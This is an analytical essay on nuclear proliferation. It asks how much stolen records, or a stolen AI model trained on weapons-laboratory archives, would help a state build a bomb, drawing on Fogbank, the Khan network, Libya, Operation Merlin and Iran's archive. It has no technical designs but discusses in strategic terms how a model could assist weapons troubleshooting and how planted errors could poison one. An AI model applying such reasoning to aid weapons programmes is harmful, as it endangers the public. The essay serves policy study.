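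NNSA denied ever losing the recipe for Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency admitted that retirements had complicated the work, but said it had been producing the material successfully since spring 2008 and that the new version was as good as the old, if not better. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that solving the problem had only required some emphasis on restarting production. Both had reasons to play down the loss, since NNSA had a reputation to protect and Nuclear Watch opposes new warheads. Still, production resumed, and the missing knowledge probably delayed it by a year at most.

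A foreign programme would find a similar gap harder to fill. The American engineers had the pilot plant, some of the original material and the requirements it had to meet, so they could tell that their product was wrong and compare it with a correct sample. Stolen records would provide only the requirements, if they included them, and a stolen model would provide only its description of them.

### The theory that the bomb could be uninvented

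In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the Edinburgh sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi generalized from cases like Livermore's. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense uninvent the bomb. The textbooks would survive, but anyone who later wanted a weapon would have to reinvent much of it rather than simply copy the old ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that even a ban on nuclear tests could erode designers' knowledge.

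Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* includes how badly the wartime physicists misjudged the difficulty of building the bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

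MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at Los Alamos and Livermore, who insisted that their computer codes did not replace human judgment. The codes simulate a nuclear explosion, and a modern one could run to a million lines. MacKenzie describes the designers' judgment as communal. Newcomers acquire it by working with experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turn out, and senior staff review their proposals. The designers had some interest in saying they were irreplaceable, since the government had stopped developing new weapons in 1991, but the skill does seem to have been rare. Dennis says the laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the country had only 50 people at that level. A press article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group says that China had by then built and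 tested 45 warheads, while a single Los Alamos designer could claim 42.

The ten-year figure applies to designers of advanced warheads, who must judge what a seemingly minor change will do, and not to designers of a first bomb. In the Nth Country Experiment, three newcomers reached a credible design in about three person-years, although they never had to build it.

The rest of the evidence comes from the spread of weapons to other countries. Britain's Los Alamos veterans had to leave their written records in America, so they compiled "a working manual" from memory, hoping to spare Britain the laborious work of the original project. MacKenzie shows that the work still took far more people than expected. Early plans for an atomic research centre assumed fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers,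 with over 1,000 on the weapon alone. The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but often they didn't know how to make the parts.

A manual written by people who had been there is about the best document a thief could hope for, so its limits are strong evidence for the theory. The timing of later programmes is weaker evidence. MacKenzie points out that they all appear to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project, but most had less money and had to wait for fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves state an important exception to the theory, which is that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

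### Replies from Sims and Dennis

The sociologist Benjamin Sims replied in 2007 that weapons knowledge is spread across many specialisms and changes more than it disappears. On this view, a small group of designers can't take all the knowledge with them when they retire, because chemists, machinists, programmers and test engineers also have parts of it. Their successors find new ways to do the work, and may understand things the older generation did not.

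Fogbank fits Sims's account fairly well. NNSA solved the problem by drawing on several of its own sites and on private companies, and the new staff came to understand a feature that the old staff had apparently never noticed. If the knowledge is spread over many specialisms, as the account suggests, a thief has a harder task because they need people in each one who can use the stolen records. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) similarly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with the loss of its materials and institutions.

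Dennis takes a position between the two, calling a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without that knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, spend more on trial and error, and take longer to get a weapon. This seems to be the best reading of the evidence, since Livermore succeeded after two years of failures, Fogbank went back into production, and Britain tested a bomb in 1952.

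It also limits how much time any stolen record can save. Suppose weaponisation takes a country four years, with 18 months spent working out information already in another country's records and the rest spent learning to do the work. Perfect records would save at most 18 months. A model could save more only by shortening the other two and a half years, which means replacing some of the practice.

Machines can already replace some manual skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers then built a machine to do the skilled work, and users now need only learn to run it. A weapon programme that can buy modern equipment likewise needs less manual skill than Los Alamos did in 1945. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that Iraq, which was very successful at buying equipment before the 1991 Gulf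 War, still needed time to learn to run it.

### Getting know-how on paper

The American laboratories try to write down what their staff know before it is lost. Los Alamos's classified library, the National Security Research Center, employs librarians, archivists and historians. It is digitizing its "mission-critical weapons data", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2024). Some of the richest material came from Rocky Flats, the closed plutonium plant. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of laboratory notebooks, reports, welding procedures and drawings in a Denver vault.

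Scientists also go back to old experiments and explain them. During the pandemic, Mark Chadwick led colleagues in producing 46 papers on the Manhattan Project's experiments, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where he works. All 46 appeared in a classified journal, but the laboratory also published 23 of them in an open one, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing those.

Records like these contain more know-how than readers might expect of documents. Scientists write notebook entries before they know how the work will end, so notebooks include failed approaches that the final report omits. A failure report records what went wrong, what people suspected and what they changed. Interviews can add rules of thumb that nobody thought worth writing down. The article that the Los Alamos Study Group reposted says veteran designers had a "fudge factor", the memory of last-minute tweaks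 and intuitive short cuts that made some tests work. When a designer describes a tweak in a recorded interview, it becomes explicit knowledge.

Even MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, allows for things that people could put into words but haven't. Interviews can capture much of that, but little of what people can't put into words and nothing of what they never noticed, such as the missing feature of Fogbank.

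A thief who takes the documents also gets these notebooks and transcripts, and could search them much as Los Alamos's staff do with Terrier. Better knowledge capture therefore makes both kinds of theft more valuable. It adds more to the value of a stolen model than to that of stolen documents only if training on the records extracts something that reading them does not.

### Judgment without written rules

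Language models learn grammar from examples without being given the rules, and they can apply it to sentences that were not in their training data. A model might learn a designer's judgment in a similar way. Suppose an archive holds thousands of design reviews in which senior staff commented on their juniors' proposals. A model trained to predict those comments might acquire some of the reviewers' sense of what causes trouble, even if no reviewer ever explained it.

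If a model could learn tacit knowledge from the reviews, some of that knowledge would exist outside people, in a file that a thief could copy. Polanyi, as Dennis explains, thought such knowledge so personal that a state could never possess it. The possibility of copying it is a better argument for the value of a stolen model than the claim that the model has memorized the archive, because stolen documents would contain the same reviews but not the ability learned from them.

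The ability is likely to be limited. Written reviews often give a verdict without the full reasons, and people rarely write down what everyone in the room already knows. Designers also formed their judgment by predicting test results and then seeing what happened. According to Dennis, between 10% and 30% of American nuclear tests served to check the codes rather than a particular weapon, which suggests how often even the best written knowledge needed correcting. The United States carried out only about 1,000 tests, which provide few examples for training a model, and much of what they produced is measurements rather than prose.

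The model's assessments would also be least reliable on unfamiliar designs. A model trained on everything Los Alamos had written by 1952 would have learned what made Los Alamos's designs work. It might usefully have shown Livermore that its first devices resembled nothing in the records, but it would have had little basis for predicting that they would fail. An open-weight model given the same records, without being trained on them, could have done the same. It could also imitate old reviews if dozens of them were supplied with a new proposal. The trained model's advantage is therefore probably real but modest, and nobody has published a measurement of it for weapons work.

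### Manual skill

Text is a much poorer substitute for manual skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches children with long lists of instructions. Workshop records can show that a part came out badly and that a slower cut helped, but they can't give a beginner the practice that lets an expert notice the problem halfway through.

A model could still help someone troubleshoot as they work. But its advice would depend on what the person tells it, and noticing the right symptom is part of the skill a beginner lacks. Trials in biology laboratories have measured how much this kind of coaching helps novices. In weapons work, the help would be only as good as the records on each fault. A model trained on Fogbank's old production records would have repeated their omission in an answer that sounded confident and complete.

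## Weapon plans sent to Pakistan and Libya

Pakistan and Libya received plans for the same Chinese warhead about twenty years apart. China had tested the warhead in 1966 (Albright 2008, *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*). Pakistan got the design in the early 1980s, built nuclear weapons and later improved the design. Libya bought its copy from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, and had done no known work on it when it handed the plans to inspectors in December 2003. The two sets of plans were much the same, so most of the difference in outcome must come from what each country could do with them.

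### Pakistan

Khan learned about gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while working with the European enrichment company Urenco, and he took that knowledge to Pakistan. According to press reports, China gave Pakistan blueprints for a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis summarises these reports cautiously, and they rely partly on accounts by Khan, who liked to publicise his own role.

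If the reports are accurate, Pakistan received a tested design and the fissile material for it, which is more than anyone could get by stealing documents or a model. Dennis still thinks the gift had "minimal effect" on how fast Pakistan built its own bomb, because its engineers still had to learn to make one. This is a judgment, as Dennis doesn't estimate how long Pakistan would have taken without the gift.

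Pakistan's later warheads suggest the Chinese design was still worth having. Albright says Pakistan developed them from the Chinese warhead and made them smaller and lighter. So the plans gave Pakistan's engineers a proven starting point, which they understood well enough to change. The gift may have spared Pakistan some failures even if it saved little time.

### What Libya bought

Libya's nuclear shopping began well before it bought any weapon plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, pieced together the history from interviews, shipping papers and equipment. The main deliveries, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), were these:

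| When | What arrived | What Libya did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | A modular plant for processing uranium | Assembled part of it and never ran it |
| Mid to late 1980s | Two boxes of microfiches describing four nuclear facilities | Built none of them |
| 1991 | Centrifuge drawings and some components | Set up a committee to study the drawings, then stopped after a UN embargo |
| 1997 | 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more | Got one machine through a successful test by October 2000 |
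| 2000 to 2003 | Two centrifuges of a better type, then parts from an order for 10,000 | Could not complete any from the parts, because no rotating parts came |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon | Stored them, by its own account |

Khan's network supplied the 1991 drawings, the deliveries from 1997 onward, and the weapon documents. Khan had first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but the Libyan official who met him declined because he judged, probably correctly, that the project demanded more industry and skilled people than Libya had.

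Inspectors found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon. After visiting its military institutes and workshops, they concluded that it could not design or manufacture weapon components. Libya had also produced no enriched uranium. By April 2002, when it moved its centrifuges for security reasons, it had not finished any cascade, the linked group of machines that enrichment requires.

Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments to the network, but the agency did not publish a total. Some of the money came up in a later Swiss trial. In *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, Albright and Rietz report evidence that the Tinners, a family of suppliers, received 22.5 million Swiss francs from Khan's right-hand man. The network had more than 50 key people, so Libya presumably paid much more in total.

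The weapon plans probably accounted for a small part of what Khan hoped to earn. Albright describes them as an ideal incentive to get customers to buy the more expensive centrifuges. If that is how Khan used them, the best-informed dealer in the trade used a nearly complete set of warhead blueprints to help sell machinery. His customers' main problem was getting enriched uranium, which the centrifuges were meant to produce.

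Some of the documents were also less useful than they looked. The microfiches were very detailed but contained nothing on the most sensitive parts of the facilities, and the numbering on the boxes suggested that some were missing. In 1991 Libyan officials felt that Khan's centrifuge information wasn't worth what they had paid for it. A buyer without experts can't easily tell in advance whether a set of plans is complete, and neither can a thief who takes whatever is on a server.

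### The files on the Tinners' computers

Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco made and supplied centrifuge equipment for Khan's network. According to Albright, Swiss investigators seized their computers in 2004 and found encrypted designs for smaller and more sophisticated nuclear weapons than the one in Libya's plans. International Business Times' *Book accuses US, Swiss of nuclear cover-up* reports that the journalists Catherine Collins and Douglas Frantz counted more than 300 schematics for two types of Pakistani weapon. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs.

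The Swiss government tried to get rid of the problem by destroying the files. In November 2007 it ordered the destruction of everything that investigators had seized from the Tinners, which came to about 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. Crail, in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, reports President Pascal Couchepin's explanation that the government wanted to keep the material away from terrorists. A diplomat who knew the case doubted this, pointing out that a country able to protect so many bank accounts could guard a few discs. The diplomat suspected that Switzerland wanted to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence. (They had been working for the CIA since 2003 at the latest.)

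The destruction missed copies in the Swiss prosecutors' own archives, which the prosecutors found at the end of 2008. These included 58 pages on making nuclear weapons. The government kept the copies until the case was over and destroyed them in 2013, as it announced in the Conseil fédéral's *Après l’entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013). It then declared that no document it had meant to destroy remained in Switzerland. The declaration did not cover other countries. Investigators had reportedly found the Tinners' hard drives in Thailand, Malaysia and South Africa, and the advanced design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. Albright and Rietz wrote after the trial in 2012 that the Tinners themselves might still have copies.

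A smuggler can also copy paper plans, but each copy takes time to make and someone has to carry it. Digital files removed most of that effort, and the IAEA singled out the electronic form of the network's weapon information as a serious concern. Digital copying also made it impossible to establish how many copies existed. A seized drive shows that one person had the designs, but not who else has them. When Albright asked what Iran or North Korea might have received, nobody outside those governments could answer confidently, and no public source has settled the question since.

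Model weights would be just as easy to copy and just as hard to recall. They would also be harder to clean up, because nobody can remove selected material from them the way officials can remove pages from a file. For the Tinners' trial, Swiss officials and IAEA specialists replaced the 58 sensitive pages with substitute sheets so that the court could still use the rest of the file. The Swiss parliament's oversight committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, criticised the government in *Fall Tinner* (2009) for not separating the dangerous documents from the ordinary evidence in time, which would have made the wholesale destruction unnecessary.

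Digital form made much less difference to what a recipient needed to use the plans. Crail notes that the advanced design could considerably shorten the work for a state trying to fit a warhead on a missile. Albright thought Iran and North Korea were both struggling with that. But both states had enrichment or plutonium programmes and their own weapon engineers, and a better file would not have given Libya either of these.

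### Absorptive capacity

The business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularised the term absorptive capacity in 1990 to explain why some firms make better use of outside research than others. They divided it into recognising valuable outside knowledge, understanding it, and putting it to use. Their main finding was that all three depend on what an organisation already knows, so firms that do their own research learn more from other people's.

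Juan Perón alienated Argentina's scientists and trusted Ronald Richter, an Austrian fraudster who had convinced him that he had valuable nuclear secrets (Hibbs, 2013, *You Can't Always Get What You Want*). In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, and other countries ridiculed the claim. A hallucinating model would pose a similar danger to a government with nobody competent to check its output.

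Successful programmes build this capacity in their own people. Alisa Carrigan's article in Physics Today finds that they almost always rely on their own scientists, many of whom trained abroad early on, and almost never recruit foreigners for important work. South Africa sent five of its laboratory heads to train at Argonne, an American national laboratory, and one of them later ran the country's atomic energy board. Pakistan also sent scientists abroad, so it had people who could read the Chinese plans critically when they arrived.

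Libya had very few such people. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes a programme so short of scientists that it couldn't dismiss the ones who didn't come to work. It hired Egyptians, some of whom went on strike when Libya and Egypt clashed in 1977. Laboratory equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Staff left other equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. Sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor.

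### Management and its limits as an explanation

Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, argues that bad management, more than lack of money or technology, explains why nuclear programmes fail. All seven countries that started dedicated weapon projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started after 1970, three got a bomb, in about 17 years on average, six had failed by 2012, and Iran's outcome was still undecided. Knowledge and equipment spread widely over the same period, so if either had been the main obstacle, the later projects should have been faster.

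Hymans thinks scientists need professional independence, and that authoritarian rulers who threaten and hurry them get worse results. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rushed machine broke on its first run. Hymans also cites a 2005 US government report, which found that Libya had bought all the items in Khan's catalogue but couldn't "put them together and make them work". Inspectors found much of the merchandise still in its crates.

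Both groups of countries are small, and they differ in more than management. International controls also got tighter, although Hymans replies that they had little force until the 1990s, well after the slowdown began. His account of Iraq is more open to dispute. He considers it a myth that Iraq was close to a bomb in 1991, because Kamel had exhausted and divided its scientists. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the programme began to make progress after the reorganisation under Kamel, and that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Both agree that Libya never came close to a bomb.

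Foreign help may even hinder a nuclear programme, which is the subject of "Stop Helping Me", a 2013 chapter by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery. According to his Wilson Center profile, he attributes the slow pace of programmes since the Manhattan Project to the difficulty of moving nuclear ideas and equipment from one setting to another. Libya's history is at least compatible with this. It ordered thousands of better centrifuges before it had a single cascade of the first type working, and then had to wait for parts from suppliers it didn't control. A programme that had built its own crude machine would have been slower at the start but might have learned more.

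The best evidence on the other side comes from Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the history of centrifuge development and concluded that nearly every state could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. Fourteen countries had managed it with only modest technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). According to a passage from Kemp's article in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a small plant would need a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, and would cost perhaps $20 million. The Tinners alone seem to have received more than that from the network, at 2014 exchange rates.

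Kemp's findings are more compatible with Hymans's than they seem. Many of the countries that mastered centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built nuclear weapons. Hymans counts only countries that tried to build them, and since 1970 many of those have had weak or chaotic governments. The slowdown may therefore partly reflect which states still wanted nuclear weapons. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the hard part is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and he names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions.

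This makes it less likely that secrecy alone will stop proliferation, but it also suggests that stolen centrifuge drawings are less useful than they seem, as the Nth Country Experiment did for stolen first designs. A state without a competent team may get nothing from such drawings. The states with the most to gain are probably those that have capable engineers but are stuck on a specific problem.

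Carrigan describes how engineers in Iran's centrifuge programme had the materials and plenty of information, yet kept losing machines for a reason they couldn't identify. The cause turned out to be a minor habit of the assembly technicians. Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks before working this out. A model trained on another country's workshop records might have suggested the answer in a minute, if anyone had written it down.

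### Would a model have helped Libya?

A model could have helped Libya most in understanding what it had bought. The committee that began studying Khan's centrifuge drawings in 1991 could have asked it what each part did, used it to translate foreign documents, and asked for simpler explanations as often as it liked. Libya might also have learned from a model that the microfiches left out the essential sections, or that it could not build a centrifuge from an order of parts that included no rotors.

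A model might also have helped with planning. Braut-Hegghammer says weak states lack the ability to plan, carry out and review complicated projects, and that scientists in both Iraq and Libya told their leaders only part of what was happening. A model could have drawn up a schedule and a list of missing equipment, or told Muammar Gaddafi, who knew no nuclear science, which questions to ask. But the quality of its advice would have depended on the quality of the reports it was given. Libya also later ignored good advice that its own official gave in 1984.

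Better troubleshooting could have saved Libya at most a little over three years in getting a centrifuge to work. Assembled machines began to arrive in June 1997, and Libya first tested one successfully in about October 2000. If a model had removed that whole delay, Libya would have had one working centrifuge in 1997 instead of 2000. It would still have lacked a finished cascade, and it never acquired the ability to make the uranium gas that centrifuges run on. The network delivered only about two tonnes of the gas, after Libya had explored buying twenty.

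Most of this help would not have required a nuclear-trained model. An open-weight model of 2026 can explain an engineering drawing, translate it and plan a project, and Libya already had the drawings. A model trained on American weapons laboratories' records would probably add little on centrifuges, since those laboratories' main work is designing weapons, not enriching uranium. Its training would be more relevant to the warhead plans, which were the part of Khan's package that Libya was furthest from being able to use.

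Libya's programme ended in 2003, so it can't show how far a current model could make up for missing engineers. AI can now do a good deal of the desk work that a small country once had to hire foreigners for, such as calculations, design reviews and technical correspondence. With that help, a programme as understaffed as Libya's might have reached its other problems sooner. It would still have needed technicians who came to work, reliable electricity, machine shops that could hold the required precision, and managers with the authority to keep a project going, and Libya repeatedly changed which government bodies ran the programme between 1986 and 2003.

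Dennis notes that if Libya had imported a complete weapons complex, it would have depended on the seller for the skills to run it. A copied model would have been a more reliable supplier than Khan, who could raise his price or stop answering, because it would have stayed available after his network collapsed. But Libya would still have needed someone to make the rotors missing from its centrifuge order.

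## Iran's flawed plans, archive and killed scientists

Iran bought from the same smuggling network as Libya, but it had engineers who could use what they received. The United States and Israel have therefore attacked Iran's weapon knowledge as well as its factories. Around 2000, the CIA gave Iran plans with deliberate errors. In 2018, Israel stole many of the records of Iran's past weapon work, and in June 2025 it killed some of the scientists who did it.

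### Operation Merlin

In 1996 the CIA began preparing plans for one component of a Russian nuclear weapon that would look genuine but never work. Most of what the public knows about this comes from the 2015 trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of leaking the operation to the journalist James Risen. The appeal ruling, *US v. Jeffrey Sterling* (2017), threw out one of his convictions and upheld the rest.

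The U.S. Department of Justice (2015) released CIA cables from the trial. In a May 1997 cable, officers wrote that they wanted to send Iran's programme "down blind alleys", waste its money and make it distrust Russian designs. A former Soviet designer helped an American national laboratory copy the real component, and the laboratory then hid errors in the plans.

The CIA first tried the plans on a second team at the laboratory, who didn't know about the errors. These experts had more than 200 years of experience between them. They found only a quarter of the errors, according to Wheeler, in *Leak Trial of CIA Whistleblower Jeffrey Sterling Merlin Meets Curveball*, and they never suspected sabotage. Even so, they fixed enough to get a version working on a laboratory bench after three months. (A witness at the trial said five, but officers wrote "three" in a cable two days after the team reported.)

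The officers took this result as good news. The team hadn't tried to build the component to fit a weapon, and the officers expected most of the remaining errors to cause trouble only at that stage. If Iran got a bench version to work, it would have "a false sense of confidence" and would probably blame its later failures on its own inexperience.

The go-between was a Russian émigré engineer code-named Merlin, whom the CIA hadn't told about the errors. When officers showed him the plans in a San Francisco hotel in November 1998, he noticed at once that the drawing and the parts list disagreed. Wheeler reports in *Government Calls Three Former and Current CIA Officers to Testify* that a CIA witness remembered him saying "This doesn't match". The laboratory replied that the mismatch was intentional, because the imaginary designer was supposed to know that certain parts were necessary without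 knowing how to make them.

People still disagree about what Merlin noticed in the plans. According to a Senate committee memo quoted in emptywheel's *DOJ Can't Keep Its Spin Straight in the Sterling Case* (2015), Sterling told the committee's staff that Merlin had recognised the flaws almost immediately. Sterling feared that a Russian scientist working for Iran could correct them. Prosecutors answered that Merlin had seen only that the plans were incomplete, and the cables support that account. But Sterling's fear was reasonable. As emptywheel's *Merlin* points out, the second Russian also questioned some details, and the CIA itself assumed that Iran had Russian help.

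Merlin took the plans to Vienna in early 2000. Nobody answered the door at Iran's mission to the IAEA, so he left them in a mailbox, according to AP's *CIA asset 'Merlin' testifies about mission at CIA leak trial*. Iran never replied. Merlin testified that he and the CIA's leaders considered the operation a success, but no public evidence shows that Iran built anything from the plans or even read them.

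### Checking a source that may be false

The laboratory's second team was about as good as any recipient could hope to have, and it missed three quarters of the errors. The weaker teams that most need stolen plans would probably miss more. Checking a design is easier than producing one, so a recipient can be less skilled than the source, but it still needs some people who can recognize a correct design.

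Spot checks catch less than one might expect. If a fraction $f$ of a source's statements are false, the chance that $n$ random checks find none of them is

$$(1 - f)^n.$$

If one statement in a hundred is false, 50 checks will find no errors about 60% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 300 checks, and in weapons work a single check may require an experiment. These figures assume that the errors are spread at random. A saboteur would put them where they are hardest to find, as the laboratory did with errors that a bench test wouldn't expose.

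Someone with a large archive can check documents against each other. A forger who changes one test result must also change the later reports that cite it, the letters that discuss it and the orders for new parts that followed. Small details can also give a forgery away, even to someone who doesn't understand weapons. The parts list that came with the supposedly Russian plans was in English, and Wheeler reports that the laboratory's expert admitted he had never seen a Russian schematic with an English parts list.

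A model's answer offers no such clues. It comes in whatever language the user asked for, and the model may invent a source if asked for one. A wrong figure might be a hallucination, an honest mistake in the records or a planted error, and the answer would look the same in all three cases. If someone had changed the figure in every document before training, the model might repeat the false figure consistently, and the thief would take that consistency as a sign that it was correct.

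Still, planted errors are probably a smaller danger with a stolen model than accidental ones. The CIA prepared its flawed plans to give to Iran, whereas a laboratory trains a model for its own staff, and false figures would damage their work. A thief who copies the model that weapons scientists use every day has fairly good reason to think nobody sabotaged it, but a buyer who gets a copy from a middleman can't be sure it is the same model. A laboratory could also leave a decoy for thieves to find, though there is no public sign that any has.

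Suspicion can keep a state from using genuine intelligence. Beria's fear of a trap is one reason the Soviet Union left the MAUD report unused for about a year. Since the Sterling trial, it has been public knowledge that the CIA gives false nuclear plans to its enemies. Wheeler reports that the agency also used Merlin to approach countries besides Iran between 2001 and 2003. Inspectors, too, have reason to doubt what they find. The Carnegie Endowment's press digest *U.S., Iran Explore Option of 10-Year Nuclear Freeze* (2015) reports that Peter Jenkins, a former British envoy to the IAEA, warned that a hostile agency could plant a "smoking gun" in Iran for inspectors to find.

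### The archive in the Tehran warehouse

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages of documents and another 55,000 files on CDs. Israeli officials estimated that this was about a fifth of the archive, according to *The Iran Nuclear Archive* by Arnold, Bunn and colleagues (2019), who were part of a Harvard group that Israeli intelligence briefed on the documents. Padovan's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* describes it as the entire archive.

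The papers mostly cover 1999 to 2003, when Iran ran a secret weapon programme called the Amad Plan. The programme had a budget and official approval to make five weapons and carry out an underground test. By late 2003, when Iran's leaders stopped most of the work, the programme had finished a weapon design and was preparing to manufacture it. It had hardly any working centrifuges, so it had no enriched uranium for the weapon. The designers had acquired several foreign weapon designs, and Israeli officials say more than a dozen foreign experts helped them.

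Iran says the archive is a fake and that it would be absurd to leave such papers in "some random warehouse." The Harvard group couldn't rule out a forgery, because it had no Farsi speakers or authentication experts and saw only what Israel chose to show. It concluded that the archive was real because the material was extensive, detailed and consistent with what was already public. The group's members didn't have to be weapon designers to make this kind of check, which would have been much harder with a model trained on the same papers.

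In August and September 2003, the leaders of Iran's programme met to plan how to shrink and hide it. Minutes of the meetings, quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, show why Iran kept the records. Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist, wanted "a policy of documenting" everything they had done. His colleague Masoud Alimohammadi agreed and added, "We should not lose quality staff".

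In 2015 and 2016, around the time of its nuclear deal with world powers, Iran sorted and indexed the papers in hundreds of binders. It hid them in shipping containers on trailers that could leave at short notice. Fear of inspectors would explain why Iran used trailers, but not why it indexed the papers so carefully. Arnold and colleagues infer that Iran wanted at least the option of returning to weapon work.

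Iran kept people from Amad as well as its documents. Israeli officials estimate that about 70% of Amad's staff moved to SPND, the defence research organisation that succeeded it. Iran's leaders evidently didn't think the documents would be enough on their own.

Israel learned a great deal from stealing the archive, but the theft may not have deprived Iran of much. The Institute for Science and International Security says that Israel destroyed another copy in June 2025, apparently in the basement of SPND's headquarters. Padovan says only that the building may have held a copy. Nobody outside Iran knows how many copies are left.

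### The killings

Israel's campaign against Iran's nuclear scientists began long before 2025. Six scientists died in earlier attacks, most of them between 2010 and 2012. The best known was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led Amad and later SPND and was killed in 2020.

On 13 June 2025, the first day of a 12-day war, Israeli strikes killed nine scientists. The Israeli military called them "knowledge centers" of the nuclear project, according to JNS's *Israeli strikes slay nine senior Iranian nuclear experts* (2025). Padovan says Israel hit their homes simultaneously so that none could be warned. Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* later reported at least 14 deaths, and in July the Institute for Science and International Security listed 19 names.

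Not all 19 were weapon scientists, and the best-supported figure for the weapon programme's losses in that war is 11. Those 11 were on a list from the Israeli military, and the Institute could connect all of them to SPND and nine to Amad. It found no such connection for the other eight. One of the eight was the wife of a man on the list. Another was an AI specialist who may have died only because a building across from his home exploded. A third has almost the same name as a man on the list and may be the same person.

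The losses in the 2026 war are much less clear. The war began on 28 February, and AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) reports that the United States and Iran agreed on a deal to halt it in June. The article describes the deaths of Iran's political and military leaders and how quickly Iran replaced them, but there seems to be no public count of the nuclear scientists who died.

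Iranian state media give only fragments. Press TV's *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA 10 days after martyrdom* (2026) is about Mahsa Taheri, a missile scientist. Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) gives an official figure of about $1.9 billion for the material losses. One of the damaged centres was a laser institute at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran. Press TV's *Stronger than before* (2026) reports that the institute resumed work within days of the attack on 3 April. Five of the 11 scientists killed in 2025 had been professors at the university. State media have an interest in exaggerating both the damage and the recovery.

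### How much time the deaths cost Iran

Many analysts think bombing can't destroy knowledge. According to a comment in RUSI's *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (2025), killing scientists won't destroy the "latent knowledge" in a country with decades of nuclear work. An analyst quoted by UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, said that the blueprints still exist and that "the next generation of PhD students will eventually figure it out".

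Arab News reports that Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, told AP the killings had thrown the programme back "by quite a number of years". The Institute for Science and International Security also expects a long recovery, because in such a secret programme only a few people probably knew the latest work in full and how the parts were meant to fit together. Padovan expects a delay of years too, but not the uninvention that MacKenzie and Spinardi described, because some scientists survive and Iran's universities can train more.

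The two sides are closer than they sound, since "eventually" could easily mean several years. They disagree about how much knowledge the dead scientists had already passed on. Ten of the 11 held university posts, so they had taught many students. One of the scientists, Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a former head of Iran's atomic energy agency, said two months before his death that the country's nuclear knowledge was spread across its universities and research centres. But students would have learned mostly openly available physics in class, and could have learned the secret weapon work only by joining it.

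The scientists' average age was 60, so many would probably have retired within ten years. Iran lost the work they would have done in that time, including training successors. It may also have lost some of the survivors' teaching, because Padovan says that Iran moved the survivors and their families to guarded villas and replaced those who taught at universities. Israel has threatened on social media to kill anyone who takes up weapon work, and this threat could hinder recruiting for longer than the deaths do.

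For a first weapon, a delay of a year or two seems more likely than the ambassador's "quite a number of years". Livermore's inexperienced designers succeeded two years after their first failure. Iran's new staff would be worse equipped, but if the records survive, they would have a finished design to follow, and some of the people who worked on it are still alive.

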